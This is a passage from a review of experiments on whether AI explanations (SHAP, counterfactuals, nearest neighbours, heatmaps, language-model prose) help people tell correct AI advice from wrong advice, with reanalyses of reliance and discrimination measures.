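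The SHAP scores did not noticeably help people tell good advice from bad. The published correlations imply that people who saw the scores made about 0.08 more helpful switches and 0.29 more harmful ones than people who did not. The standard errors are about 0.14 and 0.20, so neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The gap between these differences is 0.21, with a standard error of about 0.19, so it is not distinguishable from zero either. If the scores did affect people's ability to tell good advice from bad, they more likely harmed it than helped it.

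Matschak and colleagues surveyed participants after the task about how transparent and competent the AI seemed, and how far it was responsible for the outcome. They then fitted a model in which explanations increase perceived transparency. In this model, transparency directly reduces harmful switches, but it also leads people to trust the AI more and hold it more responsible, and both of these increase harmful switches by more than the direct effect reduces them.

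Only the first step of this model rests on random assignment, which determined who saw SHAP scores. The later steps could be confounded, because someone inclined to follow the AI may also rate it as more transparent, and people answered the survey after they had decided whether to follow it. In the model's overall figures, people who considered the AI more transparent switched more often to both right and wrong advice, by almost the same amount (standardised effects of 0.174 and 0.173). People who felt they understood the AI therefore followed its advice more often, but not more selectively.

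### Interval counterfactuals for house prices

A price prediction can miss by €5,000 or by €100,000, so it is not simply right or wrong. To measure discrimination, an experimenter would have to check whether people stay closer to the AI's figure when it is accurate than when it is far off. Two experiments from 2026 used price predictions, but neither made this check.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested a new kind of explanation called an interval counterfactual. An ordinary, or point, counterfactual gives a single altered case, such as "the model would have predicted €50,000 less for this house if its living area had been 92 square metres". An interval counterfactual instead gives a range for each feature within which the lower prediction would hold, such as a living area between 86 and 98 square metres. In principle, readers can learn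 more from these ranges about how the model behaves around the case.

The 236 participants were online workers, and the adviser was a random forest that they knew only as "the AI". It had learned from a synthetic data set based on the Dutch housing market. Each person saw SHAP scores, point counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals or no explanation, and went through three stages:

1. For 20 houses, they saw the AI's prediction with any explanation, estimated the true price, and then learned what it was.
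2. For another 20 houses, they estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction without help, and then saw the answers and the explanation.
3. For 30 houses, they chose whether to let the AI estimate the price or to do it themselves. They saw neither its prediction nor an explanation. In half of these cases, three of the house's ten features were hidden.

In the first stage, the interval group's errors were about 0.16 standard deviations smaller than those of the group without explanations, a difference that was just significant. The improvements with point counterfactuals (0.12) and SHAP scores (0.10) were not significant. The three explanation formats also did not differ significantly from one another, so the result does not support Röber and colleagues' claim that it firmly establishes that intervals are superior. In the second stage, no format made people better at predicting the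 AI's output.

In the third stage, people who had seen intervals delegated to the AI significantly more often than those who had seen no explanations. The other two groups did not. Seeing intervals multiplied a given person's estimated odds of delegating by about 54. Models of this kind can produce such large estimates when some people nearly always delegate and others hardly ever do, so the average difference between the groups was probably much smaller than this figure suggests.

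When three features were hidden, the formats no longer differed significantly from the control group. All groups then delegated more than half the time, perhaps because the missing information gave participants a good reason to do so. However, finding a significant effect in one set of 15 cases but not in the other does not prove that hiding the features removed the effect.

This stage measured only how much people used the AI. They had to decide whether to delegate before seeing its estimate, and Röber and colleagues did not vary its accuracy or test whether people delegated more often on the houses where it did well. Delegating more would probably have made people more accurate on average, because they generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves, but an advertisement that persuaded them to trust the AI would have had the same effect. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that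 they would need to vary the AI's accuracy to show whether the extra trust was warranted.

### Neighbours with adjusted prices

Estate agents have long used a version of the nearest-neighbour explanation. They value a house by finding similar houses that have sold, called comparables, and adjusting each sale price for the differences. In *Comparables XAI*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) built an explanation format on this practice, in which the AI model supplies the adjustments.

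One of their examples estimates the price of a 910-square-foot house. The first comparable house sold for $600,000 but has 1,180 square feet. Reducing its living area to match lowers the price by $77,000. Improving its condition by one grade adds $3,000, and moving it from 2.39 to 2.34 miles from the city centre adds $45,000, for an adjusted price of $571,000. Similar adjustments lower the price of a second comparable from $710,000 to $662,000. An average weighted by similarity gives an estimate of $620,000.

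Each step is a small counterfactual that shows how the model's prediction would change if one more feature matched, which users can check against their own knowledge. In this example, they might well doubt that being 0.05 miles closer to the centre is worth $45,000.

The format also contains evidence about the true price, because it starts from real sales. Let f be the model, s the house in question, c the comparable and y the comparable's sale price. If the steps follow the model exactly, then

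adjusted price = y + (f(s) − f(c)) = f(s) + (y − f(c))

The adjusted price is the AI's prediction for the house, corrected for its error on the comparable. The AI valued the house at $505,000. It valued the first comparable at $554,000, which is $46,000 too low, so an exact calculation would give $551,000 for the house. The example gives $571,000 because the method approximates the model, giving up some accuracy to keep the steps few, even and easy to follow.

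Zhang, Ren and colleagues tested the format on 330 online participants, who estimated house prices or software developers' salaries. All saw comparables with their true values and the AI's predictions. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw a linear formula fitted to the comparables, a third saw each comparable adjusted in a single step, and a fourth saw the step-by-step adjustments. Participants gave a range that they were 90 percent sure contained the true value, and the middle of the range counted as their estimate.

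People with step-by-step adjustments made significantly smaller errors than the other three groups, which did about equally well. The step-by-step group also gave narrower ranges. Two comparables led to smaller errors than one, but errors rose when people saw four instead of three.

These measures of accuracy and confidence do not show whether people could tell good predictions from bad ones. Zhang, Ren and colleagues had already found that the step-by-step method produced the most accurate estimates of the four without human involvement. Participants could therefore have reduced their errors just by copying the more accurate estimate they were shown. Ruling this out would require knowing whether they departed from that estimate when it was wrong. The experiment also had no group that saw only the AI's prediction, so it cannot show how much the comparables helped.

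A narrower range is not always better. If people say they are 90 percent sure, about nine out of ten of their ranges should contain the true price. A format that narrowed the ranges without maintaining this rate would make people overconfident. The experiment's main measures do not include how often the ranges contain the true price, although one rewards ranges that are both narrow and centred near it.

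Five property professionals also reviewed the format. They liked changing one feature at a time, which resembles how they work, but one warned that the intermediate houses are imaginary and have no market price.

In an earlier round of interviews with 25 students, Zhang, Ren and colleagues saw students judge the AI's reliability by its errors on similar cases, much as participants had in Chen, Liao and colleagues' study. One student noticed that the AI had undervalued all the comparables, so they raised their own estimate above its prediction. Another student found it hard to infer anything from the AI's errors when it had overvalued some comparables and undervalued others.

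## Deception detection and other text tasks

Most people can roughly estimate what a house is worth, but hardly anyone can tell a fake hotel review from a real one. Experiments on fake reviews therefore show how explanations affect people who have almost no knowledge to check them against. In other text tasks, such as answering quiz questions or checking factual claims, an explanation can include text that helps people work out the answer.

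### Fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, used 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half were genuine and came from TripAdvisor, and online workers had made up the rest. The adviser was a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights. It correctly classified about 87 percent of the 320 reviews in the experiment. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews after three practice reviews with feedback.

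Some groups saw an explanation without the classifier's prediction. Two of these saw the ten words with the largest weights, either highlighted in one colour or shaded by importance (a heatmap). The colours did not show whether a word pointed towards "genuine" or "fake". A third group saw two examples from the training data, the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one. These explanations helped only slightly. Participants did significantly better with either kind of highlighting than with no help, but not with the examples.

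Other groups saw the prediction, sometimes with more information:

| What people saw with the review | Accuracy | Gain over prediction alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% | |
| Prediction | 61.9% | |
| Prediction and examples | 69.7% | 7.8 points |
| Prediction and heatmap | 72.5% | 10.6 points |
| Prediction and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% | 12.7 points |

Showing the prediction alone raised accuracy by 10.8 points, and adding the heatmap raised it by about the same amount again. The accuracy statement helped at least as much as the heatmap, even though it was the same for every review and so could not show which predictions were wrong. This suggests that the explanations worked mainly by making people more willing to accept advice.

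That would be enough to produce the gains. If an adviser is right 87 percent of the time, someone who accepts a share A of its advice at random has an expected accuracy of 0.13 + 0.74 × A. Their expected accuracy would be 61.9 percent if they accepted 66 percent of the advice, and 72.5 percent if they accepted 80 percent.

Lai and Tan also tested a heatmap that highlighted words at random. People accepted 78.7 percent of the advice with the real heatmap and 73.4 percent with the random one, which was still significantly more than with the prediction alone. Lai and Tan take the difference as a sign that people got useful information from the real heatmap. However, sensible-looking highlights could also make advice more convincing whether or not it was right. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), a re-analysis of the data, found that examples, real heatmaps and random heatmaps all reliably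 improved people's decisions. Random highlights contain no information about the review, so people probably did better with them just because they followed the classifier more.

### Trust in right and wrong predictions

In all five groups that saw a prediction, people accepted right predictions more often than wrong ones. Lai and Tan conclude that people can tell the two apart to some extent, but the difference was significant only with the accuracy statement and with random highlighting. Random highlighting is unlikely to expose errors better than real highlighting, and each group made only about 210 decisions on wrong predictions, so this pattern is probably noise.

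For the real heatmap, the published figures are enough to work out acceptance of each kind of advice. Accepting right advice adds equally to a group's acceptance rate and its accuracy, so any difference between the two comes from the 13 percent of cases where the classifier was wrong:

0.787 − 0.725 = 0.13 × (W − (1 − W))

Here W, the share of wrong advice that people accepted, is about 74 percent. The heatmap group accepted about 79 percent of right advice, so its d′ was only about 0.18 and it could barely tell right advice from wrong. People without any help would have had a d′ of about 0.06 from their own guesses.

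On this task, the heatmap group lost about 18 points of accuracy by rejecting correct advice and about 10 by accepting wrong advice. Almost anything that made people more likely to accept advice would therefore have improved their accuracy.

Lai and Tan gave other groups false accuracy figures. People who read that the classifier was approximately 50 percent accurate still accepted more of its advice than people who saw no figure, although such advice would be no better than a coin toss. Adding that it was "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed this effect.

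Guo and colleagues re-analysed the experiment and found a difference that is not explained by how often people accepted the advice. The heatmap and the accuracy statement had similar reliance losses, but the accuracy statement had a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the statement helped because it describes how the advice relates to the truth, while a heatmap describes only the classifier. It is not obvious how a single accuracy figure could help people tell which predictions to accept, but perhaps those who knew that the classifier was usually right overrode it only when they had an unusually good reason.

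### Why highlights and examples were hard to use

Earlier research cited by Lai and Tan found that fake reviews tend to be less specific about a place's layout and to use less concrete language. A classifier can learn such patterns from hundreds of labelled reviews, but a reader who sees "my" highlighted cannot tell whether the word is suspicious. In the biography task, by contrast, readers knew what "adjunct" implied about someone's job.

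One participant saw many highlighted occurrences of "my" in a fake practice review and looked for the same pattern in later reviews. Lai and Tan suspect that highlights shown with no prediction might not have helped at all if participants hadn't seen the practice reviews.

The examples in the review task were less informative than the neighbours in the income task of Chen, Liao and colleagues. In the income task, both neighbours might have low incomes, which was evidence against a prediction of "above $50,000". In the review task, one example was always genuine and the other fake, so the labels favoured neither answer. Readers had to judge which example the review resembled more in the ways that distinguish honest reviewers from dishonest ones. If both examples complained about slow room service, for instance, their subject matter didn't help. People who saw examples without a prediction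 also took longer, spending 14.4 minutes on the study on average, compared with 8.3 minutes for those who saw the prediction and the accuracy statement.

The theorem of Chen, Feng and colleagues implies that someone with no relevant knowledge should accept every prediction. Doing so here would have given 87 percent accuracy, well above what any group achieved.

### Highlighting against advice alone

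In Schemmer and colleagues' 2023 hotel-review experiment, 200 participants first answered alone and then saw the AI's advice, either by itself or with highlighted features. With highlighting, RAIR (how often people switch to right advice when their first answer is wrong) rose significantly. RSR (how often they keep a right first answer against wrong advice) fell, but not significantly.

We would expect this if highlighting only made people more willing to switch, because people who are guessing have no more reason to keep a right first answer than a wrong one.

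The fall in RSR is also harder to detect than the rise in RAIR if the adviser is accurate. Suppose people are right half the time and an adviser is right 87 percent of the time, independently of them. Out of 100 cases, about 44 would count towards RAIR and only 6 or 7 towards RSR. Unless researchers include extra cases where the adviser is wrong, a non-significant fall in RSR is therefore weak evidence that RSR held steady.

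Later experiments on this task generally use LIME instead of a linear classifier's own weights. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) found that the two methods picked out many of the same words, so the change of method probably matters little. It also proposes a different way to reduce over-reliance, by showing people an explanation from a second model that disagrees with the first. People who can't judge one argument may at least learn that there is an opposing one, although they still have to decide which model to believe.

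### Highlights, guesses and evidence in a quiz game

People can better judge advice if the explanation contains facts. *What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) tested this with Quizbowl, a trivia game in which each question starts with hard clues and ends with easy ones. Players can interrupt at any point to answer. They earn ten points for a right answer and lose five for a wrong one, so they gain by answering early only if they are fairly sure.

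Each player had a computer partner that searched Wikipedia and old quiz questions for the text most similar to the clues so far. It could show three kinds of help, which the researchers switched on and off at random:

- **Guesses:** its ten best answers, each with a score.
- **Highlights:** the words in the question that mattered most to its leading answer, a form of feature attribution.
- **Evidence:** extracts from the most similar texts it had found, which amounts to a nearest-neighbour explanation.

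The analysis covered 30 quiz enthusiasts (experts), who answered 1,983 questions, and 30 online workers (novices), who answered 600. Highlights improved accuracy most for experts, and evidence improved it most for novices. Experts benefited further from seeing highlights and evidence together, but novices did not, possibly because they had too much to read.

The clues in one question about an essay included a refusal to pay a poll tax and the Mexican-American War. The evidence was an extract about Thoreau refusing to pay his poll tax because he opposed that war. Three experts who saw it correctly answered "Civil Disobedience" before they had heard half the question. Without it, the earliest correct answer came 72 percent of the way through. An extract like this lets someone who has never read Thoreau check the answer against the clues. Readers can't check whether a hotel review is fake in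 the same way by comparing it with two other reviews.

But evidence can also lead people to reject correct advice. On another question, the computer correctly guessed Copernicus, and its extract said that a preface to Copernicus's book "was not actually by him". Three experts rejected the guess, even though the question was about the author of the book, not the preface.

Novices without help waited much longer than experts before answering. With help, they answered about as early as the experts but less accurately. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the computer too much and were worse than experts at telling useful help from misleading help.

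That is plausible, but the main analysis predicts only whether the player's answer was right. It does not test whether each kind of help affected players differently when the computer's guess was right and when it was wrong. The experts also competed against each other while the novices played alone, which could affect how early they answered. Because the evidence panel named the computer's leading answer, some of its benefit may have come from seeing that answer, much as Lai and Tan's participants benefited from seeing the prediction.

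### Inductive, abductive and deductive explanations

*Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users’ Decisions* (Cau, Hauptmann et al., 2023) classifies explanations by the reasoning they require of the reader. An inductive explanation gives cases, and the reader must work out the general rule. An abductive explanation highlights parts of the input, and the reader must find the most likely reason for the prediction. A deductive explanation states the reasons and how they lead to the prediction, so the reader only has to decide whether to believe it.

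"Comparing Example, Counterfactual and Feature-Attribution Explanations for Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice" tests the three styles of explanation against advice alone on two tasks. In one, 659 people identified a handwritten digit. In the other, 665 people decided whether a Yelp review was good, average or bad. Neural networks supplied the advice.

| Style | Handwritten digits | Yelp reviews | Format |
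|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive | Three similar digits | Three similar reviews | Nearest neighbours |
| Abductive | A heatmap over the image | Highlighted words (LIME) | Local feature contribution |
| Deductive | A sentence giving the reasons for the prediction | The ten most important words for each sentiment, with their LIME weights | For digits, closest to a rule; for reviews, local feature contribution |

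On reviews, the abductive and deductive styles are therefore the same format presented in two ways.

When the network was confident about a digit, showing people the neighbours multiplied the odds that they agreed with it by about 3.8, compared with showing the advice alone. The neighbours also made people less accurate, mainly when the network was wrong. On reviews, neighbours significantly raised agreement only when the network was uncertain, and no explanation style significantly changed accuracy.

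This seems to conflict with the income and biography tasks of Chen, Liao and colleagues, where neighbours protected people from wrong advice better than LIME did. The difference may be due to how the researchers chose the neighbours. Cau and colleagues took all three from the class the network predicted. If it mistook a 4 for a 9, the reader would see three similar-looking 9s and nothing to suggest that the digit might be a 4. Chen, Liao and colleagues showed whichever two cases were closest, with their true outcomes, which could reveal that the model had been wrong about both.

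On both tasks, highlighting lowered agreement when the network was confident and raised it when the network was uncertain. If real, this effect would be the opposite of what a designer wants, but the choice of cases could explain it. Cau and colleagues used only 24 digits, eight for each explanation style, so each combination of style, network confidence, difficulty for people and correctness of the advice was represented by a single digit. They selected the reviews in the same way. If a confident error shown with highlighting happened to be obvious, people would have rejected the advice whatever the explanation.

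The explanations also failed to convey the network's uncertainty. On reviews, people who saw explanations thought the network was very confident in about 86 percent of the cases where it was confident, but also in about 78 percent of those where it wasn't.

### Language models as advisers

A language model can explain its advice in ordinary prose, which is easier to read than a set of feature weights, but it can write just as fluently in support of a wrong answer. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) used ChatGPT to generate explanations for the hotel-review task. Each prompt stated whether the review was genuine or deceptive and asked for an explanation in under 50 words, so ChatGPT was justifying a verdict it had been given.

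*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared this kind of one-sided explanation with two alternatives. Eighty participants judged whether factual claims such as "Only one spacecraft has visited the planet and Neptune has more than 13 moons" were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, read ten Wikipedia passages about each claim and gave a verdict with a short explanation. Its verdicts were right 78 percent of the time.

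There were five groups of 16 people, and each person judged 20 claims. The first group saw only the claims, the second also saw Wikipedia passages, and the third saw the claims with a one-sided explanation by ChatGPT that included its verdict. The fourth saw a contrastive explanation, made up of two ChatGPT texts, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The fifth saw both the passages and the one-sided explanation.

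Overall, people were right 59 percent of the time without help, 73 percent with passages and 74 percent with one-sided explanations. Explanations took them about one minute per claim and passages two and a half. But the averages hide a large difference:

| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
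| Passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Contrastive explanation | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two because each claim is either true or false. For the groups that never saw the verdict, d′ measures how much more often their answers matched correct verdicts than incorrect ones.

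Si and colleagues conclude that contrastive explanations reduce over-reliance. When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, people were right 21 points more often with these explanations, but when it was correct, they were right 14 points less often. Their d′ was almost the same as with one-sided explanations, so contrastive explanations seem to have made people less inclined to agree with ChatGPT without making them better at spotting its errors.

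The d′ values for the four groups with help are too close to rank. Each group made only about 70 decisions on wrong verdicts, so the difference between two values has a standard error of about 0.25, even if we treat every decision as independent. But all four groups seemed to judge claims better than the group without help.

The participants' comments show why two-sided arguments were hard to use. People mostly chose the more convincing side, but ChatGPT could invent facts to support the wrong one. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The text supporting the claim repeated this as fact, while the text against it correctly gave his rank as fifth, and a reader who didn't follow baseball could not tell which to believe. In other cases, both texts supported the same answer, which gave readers a useful clue.

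People who saw a one-sided explanation and caught an error most often did so because the text contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said that a claim about a man's death in Massachusetts and burial in New York was false, and then gave details confirming both. Later models may contradict themselves less often. If so, they will probably make fewer errors, but people will find it harder to notice the ones that remain.

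Adding the passages gave people something to check ChatGPT's explanation against, but also removed the time savings. The passages were not an independent check, because ChatGPT had based its explanation on them. When the passages lacked some of the necessary evidence, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 67.6 percent, and readers had less evidence for correcting its mistakes.

The experiment had no group that saw only ChatGPT's verdict. When ChatGPT was wrong, people with one-sided explanations did 14 points worse than people without help, but the verdict alone might have caused the whole drop. A prediction alone did have a large effect in Lai and Tan's experiment.

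*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* compared advice with and without natural-language explanations and found that the explanations did not significantly improve discrimination. This fits the older results for highlighting, where explanations made people more willing to accept advice but did little to help them judge it.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also from 2026, people who reported relying more on the AI used its explanations slightly more often in their decisions (r = 0.26), while people who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less. Reading the evidence may make people more critical, or people who already distrust the AI may be more likely to read the evidence. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by randomly assigning some people to read the evidence before they see the explanation.

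## Image classification

Nearest-neighbour explanations might work well for photographs, because even someone who has never heard of a malamute can see whether two dogs look alike. The usual alternative is a heatmap, a form of local feature contribution that colours the parts of a picture that counted most towards the prediction.

Grad-CAM is a common way to make a heatmap. The last layers of an image network turn a photograph into a stack of coarse grids. Each grid responds to some visual pattern, such as stripes, and records where in the photograph the pattern appears. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score of the predicted class would rise if each grid responded slightly more strongly. It uses the results as weights w for the grids A and keeps only the positive total:

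heatmap = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

The software then stretches this coarse grid over the photograph, so the coloured area is often a blob that covers a whole face or body.

The same grids are usually used to find the nearest neighbours too. Most of the experiments below count two photographs as similar if the network responds to them similarly. A network that confuses two species responds similarly to both, so the neighbours of a misclassified bird often belong to the wrong species. The income task of Chen, Liao and colleagues did not have this problem, because they chose neighbours without using the model.

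### Bird species

In 2024, Casolin and colleagues asked 274 people to name the species of 12 birds, before and after seeing advice from an AI that was right about seven of them. The participants were mostly psychology students and online workers. They knew only that the AI was about as accurate as an average person.

One group saw only the advice, and a second saw the advice with a SHAP heatmap. A third group saw the two most similar training images, without labels because the heatmap had none either. The fourth group saw two similar images with SHAP highlighting.

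The last column below gives a rough d′, calculated from the group averages as z(RAIR) + z(RSR).

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy after advice | RAIR | RSR | Rough d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (advice only) | 7.2 points | 41.1% | 88.8% | 0.99 |
| SHAP | 4.1 points | 33.1% | 83.7% | 0.55 |
| Neighbours | 7.3 points | 49.0% | 79.3% | 0.79 |
| Neighbours with SHAP | 5.5 points | 50.4% | 72.7% | 0.61 |

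Both RAIR (p = 0.007) and RSR (p = 0.008) differed significantly among the four groups. Casolin and colleagues then compared combinations of groups, using a method that corrects for choosing the comparisons after seeing the data. RAIR was about 17 points higher in the two groups with neighbours than in the SHAP group (99 percent interval 0.3 to 32.9). RSR was about 13 points lower in those two groups than in the group with advice alone (95 percent interval 1.0 to 24.6).

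Casolin and colleagues conclude that examples lead to more appropriate reliance on the AI when it is right, but this benefit is clear only in comparison with SHAP. Compared with advice alone, the significant effect of neighbours was that people gave up more of their correct answers.

Neighbours seem to have made people more willing to switch, whether or not they should. Assuming that people's first answers were equally accurate whether the advice was right or wrong, we estimate that the average person made about 1.2 helpful switches and 0.3 harmful ones over the 12 birds with advice alone, and about 1.4 helpful and 0.6 harmful with neighbours. The net gain is about 0.8 birds either way, which is consistent with the nearly identical gains in accuracy.

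The d′ values suggest that no format improved discrimination, but they do not establish that any format reduced it. If the groups were of equal size, the difference between advice alone and SHAP is about 1.8 standard errors, and the other two differences from advice alone are smaller. There are also three problems with the values themselves:

- They come from average rates. If people are equally good at judging advice but differ in how readily they accept it, the d′ of their average rates will be lower than their own.
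- Casolin and colleagues entered 50 percent for undefined ratios, which shrinks the differences between groups.
- There were several species to choose from, so a person and the AI could disagree and both be wrong. RAIR and RSR omit these cases. People probably accept wrong advice more readily when their own answer is also wrong, so d′ is likely to be too high in all four groups.

SHAP performed worse here than highlighting did in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, where highlighting raised RAIR. Casolin and colleagues note that their task used images and had many possible answers, while the review task had only two. Heatmap quality may also matter. Another team dropped SHAP for photographs after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful. The SHAP result is therefore only weak evidence that better image heatmaps would not help.

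### Skill and image difficulty

Casolin and colleagues also divided participants by whether their first answers were at least as accurate as the AI's. Those who were less accurate than the AI improved significantly after advice in all four groups. Among the rest, only those who saw advice alone improved, and the evidence for that was weak (90 percent interval: 0.2 to 10.0 points).

It isn't surprising that weaker participants gained more, because they had more mistakes for the AI to correct. They would have gained on average just by deferring to it.

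The differences in reliance appeared only among the more accurate participants. For them, explanations with examples raised RAIR by 1.6 to 28.6 points compared with SHAP and lowered RSR by 0.9 to 21.8 points (90 percent intervals). Being good at the task therefore did not protect people from the harmful effect of neighbours. Casolin and colleagues suggest that these participants may have engaged more with the explanations and so been more influenced by them.

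They also rated each photograph for difficulty, from clear pictures to ones where pixelation or shadow hid the bird. Advice improved accuracy more on the easier pictures. On the difficult ones, weaker participants gained most with neighbours, while stronger participants got worse with every explanation and better with advice alone. None of these differences between formats was significant, and dividing 12 pictures by difficulty leaves very few wrong recommendations in each group.

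Averaged over all four groups, the stronger participants had both higher RAIR and higher RSR on the difficult pictures. They seem to have distinguished correct from incorrect advice better, perhaps because people think harder about advice when a picture is unclear. But with so few cases per person, more of the ratios would be undefined, so the 50 percent rule could have produced some of the difference.

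### Predicting the AI's answer

In a second task, the same participants saw four new birds and had to work out from the explanation alone which species the AI had predicted. When the AI was wrong and both neighbours belonged to the species it had predicted, participants shown examples were 34 points better at identifying the prediction than those shown SHAP. Contrary to what Casolin and colleagues had expected, participants who could predict the AI better did not rely on it more appropriately.

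This makes sense because, in the first task, both neighbours belonged to the AI's predicted species for all but two of the birds, one with right advice and one with wrong advice. So for four of the five wrong recommendations, people saw two pictures of the wrong species that resembled the bird. Anyone could tell from these pictures which species the AI had predicted, but the pictures also gave people a reason to believe the wrong prediction.

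### Everyday objects and dog breeds

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared heatmaps with neighbours in two experiments. In one, 161 people judged pictures from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 categories of animals and objects. In the other, 159 people judged pictures of 120 dog breeds. The adviser was ResNet-34, a neural network that labels about 73 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly.

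Participants saw the network's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. One group saw nothing more. The others also saw one of the following:

- **Grad-CAM:** a heatmap made with the method described above.
- **Extremal perturbation:** a heatmap of the small area that gives the predicted class the highest score when the rest of the picture is hidden.
- **Salient object:** a heatmap of the most prominent object, from a separate program that ignores the classifier.
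- **Neighbours:** the three most similar training pictures *from the predicted class*.

All participants, including the group without explanations, also saw a definition of the predicted class and three random pictures of it before each question. The experiment therefore tested what the nearest examples add to three random ones.

Nguyen and colleagues report accuracy separately for right and wrong labels on unaltered pictures. Participants could only accept or reject each label, so these figures also give the acceptance rates and d′.

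| Explanation | Objects: right accepted | Objects: wrong accepted | d′ | Dogs: right accepted | Dogs: wrong accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 39.2% | 1.34 | 75.1% | 58.3% | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 1.47 | 77.9% | 60.5% | 0.50 |
| Extremal perturbation | 86.7% | 39.7% | 1.37 | 79.0% | 67.5% | 0.35 |
| Salient object | 83.8% | 39.6% | 1.25 | 71.2% | 53.8% | 0.46 |
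| Neighbours | 89.3% | 36.7% | 1.58 | 79.6% | 67.0% | 0.39 |

On ImageNet, nearest-neighbour examples led people to accept more correct labels and fewer wrong ones, as a good explanation should. On dog images, the examples raised acceptance of correct labels by 4 points but of wrong labels by 9.

The improvement in d′ on ImageNet is only about 1.5 standard errors, even if we treat every decision as independent. Nguyen and colleagues found that people shown neighbours were significantly more accurate overall than people shown Grad-CAM or the salient-object map, but do not report a significant difference from people shown no explanations.

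The pictures suggest that neighbours did better on ImageNet because they helped people spot wrong labels and accept right labels for confusing pictures. In one case, the network labelled a bee eater as a lorikeet. The neighbours showed lorikeets, whose blue and orange pattern looked nothing like the bird in the picture, so people could see the mistake. In another, an African hunting dog was partly hidden, and close-ups of other hunting dogs helped people recognise it.

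In the dog experiment, the network misclassified an Eskimo dog as a malamute. The neighbours were similar-looking malamutes, and most people don't know which small differences separate the breeds. Grad-CAM often highlighted the dog's whole face, which seemed a sensible place to find evidence, but the highlighting did not show which feature mattered.

People accepted the fewest wrong dog labels when they saw the salient-object map, which contained no information about the network. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this low acceptance to the map's poor quality, since it sometimes highlighted irrelevant areas and made people distrust the label. People who saw the map also rejected more right labels, and their d′ was almost the same as without an explanation. The map would look like the best format for dogs if it were judged only on the network's errors.

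### How the mix of pictures changes the ranking

Nguyen and colleagues chose pictures so that two-thirds of the labels were wrong. Half of the wrong labels came from adversarial images, which the researchers altered slightly to fool the network. On these pictures, people who saw neighbours judged 57.2 percent of the dogs correctly, significantly fewer than the 61.7 percent for people without explanations.

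But when Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results for unaltered dog pictures to match how often each kind normally occurs, the group shown neighbours was the most accurate, at 82.9 percent. It was the only group to beat a simple rule that accepts any label with at least 50 percent confidence, which would be right 81.1 percent of the time.

The network labels about 71 percent of the dog pictures correctly with high confidence. People accepted 97.5 percent of those labels when they saw neighbours, compared with 86.7 percent when they saw no explanations. Because so many labels were right, greater acceptance was enough to raise accuracy, so this reversal does not show that neighbours helped people recognise errors.

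Some answers scored as errors may also have been correct. On ImageNet pictures where the network had low confidence, the official label was debatable in about 63 percent of the cases that people who were shown neighbours got wrong. One picture showed a prominent spider, and its neighbours were very similar, but the official label was "spider web". Someone who accepted the AI's answer of "spider" would count as over-relying on it in an experiment.

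Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet task with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw neighbours were right 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 68.0 percent for the five who saw Grad-CAM. This agrees with the main result, but the groups are tiny and none of the researchers worked without an explanation.

### Heatmaps against prototypes

Some networks use prototypes to make predictions, so the explanation is part of the calculation. ProtoPNet, for example, learns ten small image patches for each bird species. It finds the region of a new photograph that best matches each patch, scores the matches, and predicts the species with the highest weighted total. ProtoTree arranges its patches in a decision tree and checks at each step whether the photograph contains a certain patch.

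*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared these two networks with two kinds of heatmap, one from Grad-CAM and one from BagNet. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the picture, so its heatmap shows the evidence it used. The study recruited 50 participants online for each combination of method and task.

In the first task, people saw a photograph of a bird with one explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. Kim and colleagues hid the name of the predicted species so that people had to use the explanation instead of their knowledge of birds. In the second task, people saw explanations for four possible species side by side and had to pick the right one, so random guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time.

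| Method | Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | d′ | Right choice out of four when the network was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Heatmap | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 | 71.2% |
| BagNet | Heatmap | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | Prototypes | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | Prototypes | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 | 33.8% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions, whichever method they saw. Neither kind of explanation was consistently better. A heatmap and a prototype network had the two highest values of d′, and another heatmap and prototype network had the two lowest. Even these differences are uncertain, because the standard error of the difference between two methods is about 0.2.

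Grad-CAM did much better in the second task, but only when the network was right. When it was wrong, people identified the correct species 26.4 percent of the time, which is close to chance, though they identified the species the network had predicted 53.6 percent of the time. The heatmaps therefore gave people some idea of what the network had predicted but no useful evidence about the bird, so they didn't help people decide whether to trust the prediction.

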